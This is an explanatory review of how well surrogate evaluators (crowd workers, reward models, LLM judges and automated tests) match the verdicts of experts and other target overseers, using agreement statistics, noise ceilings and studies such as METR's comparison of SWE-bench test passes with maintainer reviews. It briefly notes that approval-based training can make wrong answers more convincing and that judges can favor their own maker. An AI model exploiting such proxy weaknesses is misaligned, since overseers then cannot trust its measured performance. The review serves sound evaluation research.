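# How well surrogate evaluators predict the judgments of real overseers

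## What is a surrogate evaluator, and how is its accuracy measured?

A surrogate evaluator, or proxy, is a person, group or program that gives a verdict in place of the target overseer. The target overseer is the clinician, court, regulator, user or affected group whose judgment ultimately matters. Developers of AI systems rely on proxies because target overseers are scarce and expensive, and they cannot read everything the systems produce.

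A hospital might want an AI system to draft replies to patients' messages. A physician would have to approve each reply before it goes out. The developers want to compare dozens of versions of the system on thousands of messages, but no physician has time to read all the drafts. They therefore give a second language model the hospital's guidelines and have it mark each draft "accept" or "reject". The physician is the target overseer and the second model is the proxy. The developers' results are only as good as the match between the model's marks and the physician's. The same would be true if they had hired online workers to do the marking.

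### Where proxies enter AI work

Many chat systems learn from preference labels. A rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The rater may be a human annotator, an expert, another AI system or an automatic checker. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the choice of rater determines which distinctions the system can learn. Raters cannot label every answer produced during training, so developers fit a reward model to the labels they have. This network takes a request and an answer and returns a single number.

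The usual recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the network gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

A reward model scores two answers and uses the difference to predict which one a rater will prefer. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance; a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding five points to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the network until it gives the answers raters chose a high probability of being preferred to the ones they rejected. The model can still mispredict those raters, and the raters can disagree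 with the target overseers. If online workers supplied the labels and physicians are the target overseers, testing the model on fresh labels from the same workers measures how well it predicts the workers, not how well it predicts the physicians.

Developers also use proxies for much of their testing. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score or compare outputs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of evaluating language models. Tests of AI agents often require someone for the agent to talk to, such as a customer who wants to change a booking. Developers commonly use a simulated user for this, which is a language model that plays the customer and sometimes rates the conversation afterwards.

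### Agreement, kappa and correlation

Suppose the physician and the proxy mark the same 100 drafts, with this result:

| | Physician accepts | Physician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy accepts | 87 | 8 | 95 |
| Proxy rejects | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which the two verdicts match, here 87 plus 2 out of 100, or 89%. A program that accepted every draft would do slightly better, at 90%.

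Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The physician accepts 90% of drafts and the proxy 95%. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept 85.5% of drafts and both would reject 0.5%, so chance agreement is 86%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance, 0.03, by the most that was possible, 0.14, which gives about 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The program that accepts everything gets 0. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows directly that the proxy caught only 2 of the 10 drafts the physician rejected. For a hospital that wants to keep bad replies away from patients, this is probably the figure to look at first.

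Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if one verdict is much more common than the other. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this well-known weakness as a paradox. A proxy that is right on 90% of good drafts and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 on a set that is half good and half bad. The same proxy's kappa falls to 0.59 when 90% of the drafts are good, and to 0.14 when 99% are. Critics also object to how the formula defines chance agreement. As *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains, two experts who both recognize that nearly every case is fine get no credit for their expertise, because the formula treats them as if they were guessing.

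This makes kappas from different studies hard to compare. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, with a median of 0.78, but without the acceptance rates we can't tell how much of that spread comes from the judges. Kappa can also be hard to compare with raw agreement within a single study. Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with expert verdicts, and report that a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. The correction for chance does not explain the whole drop, because their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that the experts called a tie.

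When the verdicts are scores, the usual statistic is the correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely the proxy's scores rise and fall with the target's. It doesn't reflect whether the scores are at the same level, so a proxy that marks every essay exactly one point below the examiner has a correlation of 1 even though every mark is wrong. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports the average size of the judge's errors alongside the correlation, and adds a kappa for pass or fail, the key decision in German grading.

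*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that measured both correlation and agreement. Three expert annotators compared 1,994 machine-written answers with reference answers and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1. Then 54 LLM judges did the same task. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score and moved on to a second test, which measured agreement using kappa. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801, and a judge passed if its kappa with them was no more than one standard deviation below that. Of the 36 judges, 27 passed.

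Han and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the second step with a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low, which gives it a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The nine real judges that failed this step had much higher kappas, from 0.71 to 0.75, and the weakest judge that passed also had 0.75. The cut-off therefore separates judges with very similar kappas, and it depends on a standard deviation calculated from only three pairs of annotators. The hypothetical judge shows that a high correlation doesn't guarantee close agreement, but on this task most judges with high correlations also had decent agreement.

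### The noise ceiling

Target overseers disagree with each other and with themselves. Software maintainers, for instance, approved only 68% of human-written patches when they reviewed them again. This inconsistency limits how closely a proxy can be expected to match their verdicts. The highest agreement it can be expected to reach is called the noise ceiling.

For correlations there is a formula. Treat each score as a true value plus random error, and call the share of the variation that comes from the true values the reliability of the scores. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to the target's, the two sets of scores have only the true values in common, and it follows that

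highest possible correlation = √(reliability of proxy × reliability of target).

Researchers estimate human and model reliability from repeated measurements. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimated human reliability by splitting the raters into halves and correlating the halves' average ratings, and model reliability by comparing ten separately trained copies of the same network.

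*Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, found a correlation of 0.70. If both measures have a reliability of 0.73, the observed correlation cannot be expected to exceed 0.73, so 0.70 is close to the maximum. Correcting for noise raises it to 0.96. Both the ceiling and the correction depend on the reliability estimate. With an estimate of 0.84, the corrected correlation is 0.83.

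Researchers often treat the agreement between two human raters as the upper limit on a surrogate's accuracy. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that this limit is too low when the target is an average of several raters, because averaging removes some of the noise. On a collection of essays by English learners, agreement between two raters averaged 0.50 on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. A program with the same error as one rater would reach 0.58 against the average of the two, and an ideal program would reach 0.82. One automated scorer reached 0.69, which is above the agreement between raters but well below the ideal program's score, though it was measured on a different split of the essays.

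The gap grows with the number of raters. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) tested an automated scorer of spoken English on data in which about 80 trained raters had judged each speech. Two raters correlated at 0.39 on average, and one rater correlated at 0.62 with the consensus of all 80. The theoretical maximum correlation with the consensus was 0.99, because the average of 80 ratings contains almost no noise. The scorer reached 0.82, so it predicts the consensus better than most single raters do, but it still makes errors that human disagreement cannot explain.

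A ceiling also helps show whether a low correlation comes from a weak evaluator or from noisy ratings. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling for data in which some items have many more ratings than others, and applies it to a program that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. On clips with bursts of distortion, the program's correlation with the ratings was only 0.39. The ceiling was 0.70 for those clips and 0.95 for the whole collection, so the ratings were noisier than usual, but the program was also weak because its correlation fell well below 0.70.

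The same comparison can be made informally with kappa. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in chatbots, an LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). On that evidence, the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, although agreement between annotators was measured on only 90 comparisons.

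The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often are not. If all the physicians in a panel share a prejudice, averaging their scores does not remove it, and a proxy with the same prejudice can score above the calculated ceiling without being any closer to the truth. A reliable proxy can also be inaccurate. Norman and colleagues found two judges that nearly always repeated their own verdicts but clearly favored answers based on whether they came first or second.

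### Four things a proxy may have to predict

The hospital's developers could use their proxy to predict four things: a single verdict (whether the physician will accept a particular draft), a ranking (which of several drafting systems she would rank highest), an absolute level (what share of a system's drafts she would accept), and a difference between groups (whether that share is lower for some patients, such as those who write in Spanish). A proxy can do well on one of these and badly on another.

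*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on single verdicts and rankings. Han and Kim had five LLM judges re-decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The judges agreed poorly with the individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22. Yet two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 (kappa 0.27) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (kappa 0.30), ranked the nine competing systems almost as the voters did, each reversing only two of the 36 possible pairs. Errors on individual answers can cancel out over many comparisons if they don't favor particular systems. The votes are also noisy, since each is one user's opinion.

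Averaging does not always produce a reliable ranking. Two larger Claude models had only slightly lower kappas, 0.20 and 0.22, but put six pairs of systems in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, got 15 wrong, not much better than a random ordering. Han and Kim had predicted before the experiment that rankings would hold up across judges, but the results did not support this. Averaging also helped in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), where LLM judges and people rated traits such as deference in chatbot responses. Correlations on single responses ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, and improved substantially when averages for whole models were compared.

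Ranking systems is also different from choosing among answers to one request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had an LLM judge score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 requests. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from requests where all the answers were good or all were bad, and recognizing those requests does not help in choosing among their answers. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave identical scores in about two thirds of the comparisons.

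To predict absolute levels, a proxy must be as strict as the target. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on office work, stronger models were generally harsher judges than weaker ones, but capable judges kept the broad order of the systems, with changes mostly in the middle of the table. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that the order was more stable than the scores. A good rank correlation can still overstate a judge's accuracy. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, warns that good correlations are easier to get when the systems differ widely in quality, and a judge that separates good systems from poor ones may still be unable to tell the best two apart. A proxy can also estimate the overall level fairly well but fail to identify the bad items. In the hospital example, the proxy puts the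 acceptance rate at 95% when the true figure is 90%, a fairly small error, but misses eight of the ten bad drafts.

Errors that differ between groups are easy to overlook, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Suppose the physician accepts 90% of replies in both English and Spanish, while the proxy accepts 95% of the English replies and 85% of the Spanish ones. With equal numbers of each, the proxy's overall rate is exactly right, but its judgments show a ten-point gap between the languages that does not exist in the physician's. Similar errors can occur between groups of systems. In Han and Kim's experiment, Flash-Lite, one of the two judges closest to the voters' ranking, favored systems from Google, its own maker, more often than the voters did, and all five judges rated the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters had.

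## Do crowd raters reach the same verdicts as domain experts?

Crowd raters are paid online workers who judge outputs without special expertise. The average rating from several crowd raters can match an expert's on simple tasks. Their verdicts often differ from experts' on translations, stories and specialist proposals, and they are particularly poor at finding the few bad outputs among many good ones.

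### Simple labels

Much of the confidence in crowd raters goes back to a 2008 paper, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* Snow, O'Connor and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, label five sets of items that experts had already labeled. Ten workers labeled each item, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

In one task, workers rated the anger, fear, joy and other emotions in 100 news headlines. A single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the experts', compared with 0.58 for one expert against the other experts. Averaging four workers' ratings was enough to match one expert, and averaging ten raised the correlation to 0.67. The number needed to match an expert varied by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, but ten fell slightly short for fear.

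The other tasks gave similar results. When workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, the majority vote of ten agreed with the expert label on 89.7% of pairs, while experts agreed with each other on 91% to 96%. When workers chose the sense of "president" in 177 passages, the majority differed from the expert label only once, and in that case the expert label was wrong.

Averaging ratings works well here because nearly anyone can tell whether a headline is sad, so most mistakes are individual slips. It helps much less when all the raters lack the same knowledge.

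### Translations and stories

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. They compared ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, some produced by people and the rest by leading machine systems of 2020.

| Average score | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
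|---|---|---|
| English to German: best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English to German: best machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| English to German: worst machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 |
| Chinese to English: best human translation | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese to English: best machine system | 5.11 | 4.03 |
| Chinese to English: worst machine system | 4.83 | 3.89 |

The crowd workers were much more lenient toward the machines than the professionals were, and saw little difference between any of the translations. From Chinese to English, they gave their highest score to a system that the professionals placed seventh, and they ranked 17 of the 45 pairs in the opposite order from the professionals. Some of those reversals hardly matter, because the professionals gave the machine systems similar scores. But the crowd placed one of the two human translations seventh, while the professionals put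 both clearly ahead of every machine.

The crowd did much better at ranking the German translations, reversing only three of the 45 pairs. Two of those reversals involved a human translation that linguists had reworded to be less literal. Professionals ranked it above all the machine systems, but the crowd ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check.

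The study's best-known result comes from comparing a second panel of professionals with the official results of that year's WMT translation competition. The panel marked every error and its severity, with five penalty points for most major errors and one for most minor ones, and its ranking differed sharply from the official one. For Chinese to English, a human translation came last of nine in the official scores but ahead of every machine in the professionals' error marks. This is weaker evidence about crowds, though, because the scoring methods also differed and the official raters for English to German were researchers and translators.

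Crowd raters had similar trouble with stories. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate short stories, some written by Reddit users and others generated by GPT-2, an early language model. Teachers clearly preferred the human stories. Workers who saw only one kind of story gave both kinds about the same scores, but workers scored the human stories higher when they saw both kinds side by side. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) repeated the test with other teachers, who also preferred the human stories, though less clearly on grammar.

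Part of the problem was lack of effort. Workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story supplied about 42% of the ratings. Mechanical Turk's timer can hide this. It recorded an average of six minutes per story for one worker whose median time was actually 13 seconds. Agreement about the coherence of the same human-written stories also varied by day, from 0.14 on one day to −0.03 on another, on a scale similar to kappa. Removing the hasty workers from the second day's results raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33 out of 5.

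### Fluent text and rare errors

As models write better, their remaining mistakes may become harder for non-experts to notice. Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, describes a study led by Zixiu Wu and Simone Balloccu on "reflections", in which a therapist restates what a client has said. Therapists and lay people judged whether machine-written reflections were appropriate. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.74 for reflections from GPT-2 but only 0.44 for those from GPT-3, its more capable successor.

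Reiter suggests that GPT-3's problems were subtler or that its fluency misled lay raters. GPT-3's reflections may also have varied less in quality, which would lower the correlation even if the lay raters were just as perceptive. Lay raters were also more easily influenced by the other texts they saw. Both groups judged real therapists' reflections more harshly when these appeared among GPT-3's rather than GPT-2's, but the effect was considerably stronger in lay raters.

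Most of these comparisons used systems far weaker than current ones. If the decline from GPT-2 to GPT-3 reflects subtler errors, crowd raters would probably do worse on today's models than they did in these comparisons, especially because training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing to non-experts.

Many developers mainly want to know whether raters can find the bad outputs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, using news summaries from older systems. They counted a summary as bad if three people who had developed summarization systems gave it an average rating of 3 or less out of 5.

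| Criterion | Summaries the developers judged bad | Share of these that the crowd caught | Share of the crowd's "bad" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 22% | 46% |
| Factual consistency | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| Fluency | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Relevance | 21% | 17% | 24% |

Only 8% of the summaries the crowd picked as factually inconsistent were inconsistent, compared with about 10% for random picking. On the other three criteria, the crowd did only slightly better than random picking. The crowd's pooled ratings were no better at identifying bad summaries than the best individual crowd rater's. GPT-4 did better than the crowd on all four criteria, although it missed about half of the incoherent summaries.

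Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They used 50 summaries of posts from a telecom company's customer forum. Workers first had to pass a German test and a test of judging summaries, and the researchers discarded answers that took less than 90 seconds. Twenty-four workers rated each summary. Their average ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.83 for structure and coherence, 0.73 for overall quality, 0.58 for avoiding repetition, and only 0.46 for the usefulness of the original posts. After five to eight raters, adding more made little difference. Agreement was generally higher when the texts were short and easy to read.

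The careful screening and large number of raters probably explain some of the contrast with Li and colleagues. The experts also differed, since the German study used two master's students in linguistics, who may have been closer to the crowd in what they knew and noticed than professional developers would be. The two studies also measured different things, and raters whose scores correlate well with the experts' can still miss many bad summaries.

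### Specialist subjects

In *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems*, Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues (2025) tested whether crowds do worse as a subject becomes more specialized. They used 104 proposals, 26 from each of four climate change contests in which expert juries had decided which proposals should advance. The least specialized contest was about changing public attitudes, and the most specialized was about energy supply. Crowd workers each scored six proposals from 1 to 4, and 143 workers remained after the researchers excluded those who seemed careless or fraudulent. A proposal passed if its average score was at least 2.5.

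The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the crowd's accuracy on proposals the jury advanced and its accuracy on those the jury rejected. Approving every proposal would score 50%. The crowd scored 79% in the contest on attitudes, 56% in the next, and 50% in the two most specialized, where it approved every proposal.

The crowd's scores still contained some useful information. When the researchers ranked the proposals by average score and passed only as many as the jury had, balanced accuracy in the energy contest rose from 50% to 69%. In the land use contest it rose only to 54%. Each contest had so few proposals that none of these improvements was statistically significant, and the method requires knowing how many proposals should pass. But the results suggest that the crowd did poorly partly because it was reluctant to reject proposals.

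Crowd raters also relied more on presentation than the juries did. One extra point for presentation multiplied a crowd worker's odds of advancing a proposal by 4.8, while an extra point for novelty, feasibility or impact multiplied them by about 1.7. The juries gave presentation nearly as much weight (4.2), but they gave the other three criteria much more (2.6 to 3.5). In the energy contest, the crowd's multiplier for presentation rose to 11.5. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a 2022 survey, describes earlier research with similar findings, in which Mechanical Turk workers tended to judge generated text by its form rather than its content.

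### What experts and lay users look for

Experts and lay people also disagree about what a good answer should contain. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five dietitians, five math teachers and ten people who had used nutrition or tutoring services. Each person wrote criteria for answers to three requests, first after reading only the request and then after seeing answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

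For a request about breakfast cereals, one dietitian wanted the answer to recommend products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fiber and protein. A lay user wanted it to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. An answer could fully meet the lay user's criterion while recommending a very sugary cereal. Five language models also wrote criteria, which were more generic and mostly restated the request.

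Lay users asked for plain language, clear layout and affordable food. They know better than a dietitian whether they can understand and follow the advice, so their criteria are not just a weaker version of the experts'. On those questions lay users are the target overseers, as members of a group may be on whether a remark harms them.

Experts wrote many of their most specialized criteria before they saw any answers. After they saw the answers, the criteria from all three sources became more alike, because everyone was reacting to what the answers contained. That makes it easier to overlook something that all the answers left out. This small interview study suggests having experts write their criteria before they see any answers, though it did not test whether crowd raters would make better judgments using those criteria.

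### Expert disagreement and better crowds

Experts are an imperfect standard because they disagree with each other, so some of the gap between crowds and experts is noise. The two experts in the German study disagreed so often at first that they had to meet and discuss their ratings to reach acceptable agreement. The English teachers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues spent longer on GPT-2's stories than on the human ones and agreed less about GPT-2's.

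The translation results show that noise can't fully explain why crowd raters and professionals disagree. Individual translators differed considerably in how harshly they marked errors, and the two professional panels agreed only moderately about single sentences. But when Freitag and colleagues averaged the scores, the panels ranked the systems almost identically, despite having no members in common and using different scoring methods. They disagreed about one pair of systems out of 45 from English to German, and about none from Chinese to English, apart from a tie. The crowd's scores were also averaged, over at least 1,400 sentences per system, but the crowd's ranking from Chinese to English was still very different.

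Better selection of crowd workers narrows the gap with experts, but some methods work better than others. Karpinska and colleagues found that limiting the task to experienced workers in English-speaking countries with approval rates above 90% brought ratings closer to the teachers', though substantial differences remained. Requiring an approval rate of at least 99% did not noticeably change the share of hasty ratings, probably because employers on Mechanical Turk rarely reject work, so almost everyone has a high approval rate. In *Assessing Educational Quality*, Moore, Bier and Stamper (2024) had 84 crowd workers assess 30 test questions using standard rubrics. Workers recruited through Prolific gave better assessments than those recruited through Mechanical Turk.

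Short training has been less successful. *All That's Human Is Not Gold* (2021) tested whether detailed instructions, annotated examples and paired examples helped evaluators recognize text written by GPT-3. Accuracy reached at most 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the improvement was not significant across the three kinds of text. Recognizing machine-written text is a different task from judging its quality, but the result gives little reason to expect short training to make crowd raters judge as experts do.

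Testing workers on the task itself looks more promising. The German study tested them before the work began. Snow and colleagues instead measured each worker's accuracy on examples with expert labels, then gave the more accurate workers more weight in the vote. This raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they put events in order. Most workers could already do these simple tasks fairly well, but weighting can't help much when none of the workers can see the error.

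## Do automated judges reach the same verdicts as domain experts?

Developers mostly automate judging by running software tests on code and asking LLM judges to assess written answers. Software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass one well-known set of tests, even after accounting for the maintainers' own inconsistency. When LLM judges check an answer against criteria that experts have written, they often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. They tend to do worse when they have to know for themselves what a good answer contains.

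### Software tests and maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as a success if the changed code passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads the patch and either merges it into the project or asks for changes.

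In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how well the tests predict maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

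The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the noise ceiling and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the tests' pass rates. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

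The adjustment is only approximate. With 47 human patches, sampling error alone could put their true acceptance rate between about 55% and 81%. The model with 34% of its patches accepted would then have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, since these were already part of the projects. The gap appeared in all three projects but ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so some of that difference may come from that reviewer's strictness.

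Maintainers mainly rejected patches that didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught the first two kinds of failure, but tests like these are not designed to detect poor style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that maintainers rejected only for quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

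The gap remains even when patches that need only finishing touches count as successes. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human patches met this looser standard, but the models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

The study has several limitations, most of which METR points out. The merge decisions were hypothetical, and the maintainers could not run the automatic checks they normally use. The agents also had only one attempt at each problem, while human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents can't write code that maintainers would merge, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

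The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available when released. All five models are now out of date, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

The gap matters because forecasts of AI progress often rely on test scores. METR estimated the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are unreliable because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the task length.

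Tests can also be too strict. METR found little sign of this in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports much worse results for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34% of the public tasks. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected working code, while others accepted incomplete solutions.

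OpenAI also had AI agents review the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. The engineers and the agent review disagreed most about tests that checked too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review did so in 4.1%. The agents seem to have been less likely than the engineers to notice that something was missing, a weakness LLM judges also show in medicine.

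### Checking answers against experts' criteria

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues report some of the best results for LLM judges in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,100 questions in law and finance. For each question, a professional wrote 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer discusses a particular section of the tax code. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for things a good answer should avoid. An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the weights determine the score.

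Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three language model judges mark answers to 101 of the questions. The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. Two of the judges, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts about as closely, with an average kappa of about 0.60. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less closely, with an average of 0.54.

The automated judges had a fairly easy job because the experts had already done much of the hard work by writing the criteria. For example, a careful reader can tell whether an answer discusses a certain section of the tax code, even if it takes a tax lawyer to know that the section is irrelevant to the client's question. The comparison also covers only individual criteria, so it doesn't show whether the weighted total matches an expert's overall opinion of an answer, or what happens when an answer contains a serious mistake that none of the criteria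 cover.

Judges do even better on narrower tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses from other models' answers and decided whether a clinician's argument had changed a model's final diagnosis. An experienced clinician checked the results and found that at least 95% of the items each judge identified were correct, and that the judges identified at least 96% of the items they should have.

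Shared scoring rules can also help with broader judgments. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians and an LLM judge used the same rubrics to score 150 AI-written clinical notes from the ClinicalBench benchmark. Their scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the rubric. These correlations are strong, but they don't show whether the judge was as strict as the physicians.

### Asking for an overall verdict

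Sometimes an LLM judge also does well without detailed criteria for each question. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports about language models. They recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and five of them judged each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the individual verdicts and matched the majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs. The experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

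The experts agreed with each other barely more often than the 50% expected from coin flips, so exceeding that rate is not very impressive. A more useful comparison is with an ideal judge that always sides with the majority, which would have matched about three quarters of the individual verdicts given how much these experts disagreed. GPT-5.5 was not far below that maximum. But ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's agreement with the experts runs from 54% to 80%.

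Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found the opposite pattern. They asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5's answers to 25 requests in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, as did ten lay people per field in a follow-up study.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
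|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist raised its agreement with the experts by four points, but a changed verdict on a single pair could account for that increase. The instruction lowered its agreement with the psychologists about which answer was clearer from 70% to 40%, though few pairs included that question.

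The written explanations help show why the verdicts differed. Experts objected to advice they considered wrong or dangerous, such as an answer that suggested a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems, and many of its explanations repeated details from the request or the answer. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The psychologists often preferred short answers, because too much information can confuse or worry a client.

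The results in law are also poor, but the evidence is thin. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, used passages from the facts of cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. A legal expert read 30 sets of these passages and decided whether each set supported the finding and was sufficient to reach it. Three older open-weight models answered the same questions. Without worked examples, their kappas with the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, and the confidence interval for the best result ran from 0.05 to 0.71.

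The three models also often disagreed with each other about the same document. Adding the expert's verdicts on other cases as examples helped Gemma but lowered the best model, Llama 3.1, in its agreement with the expert. Because only one expert gave verdicts, the study can't show how closely a second lawyer would have matched them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) also found that an LLM's grades differed substantially from those of human examiners, in this case on a qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears disputes over public contracts.

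A much larger comparison shows that the result depends strongly on the task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested how well 11 language models reproduced the human judgments in 20 existing datasets, a collection they call JUDGE-BENCH. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, the best model on average. The last column gives the agreement between one human rater and the combined verdict of all the raters.

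| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Replies in conversations about set topics | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of news summaries | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English to German translation | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |

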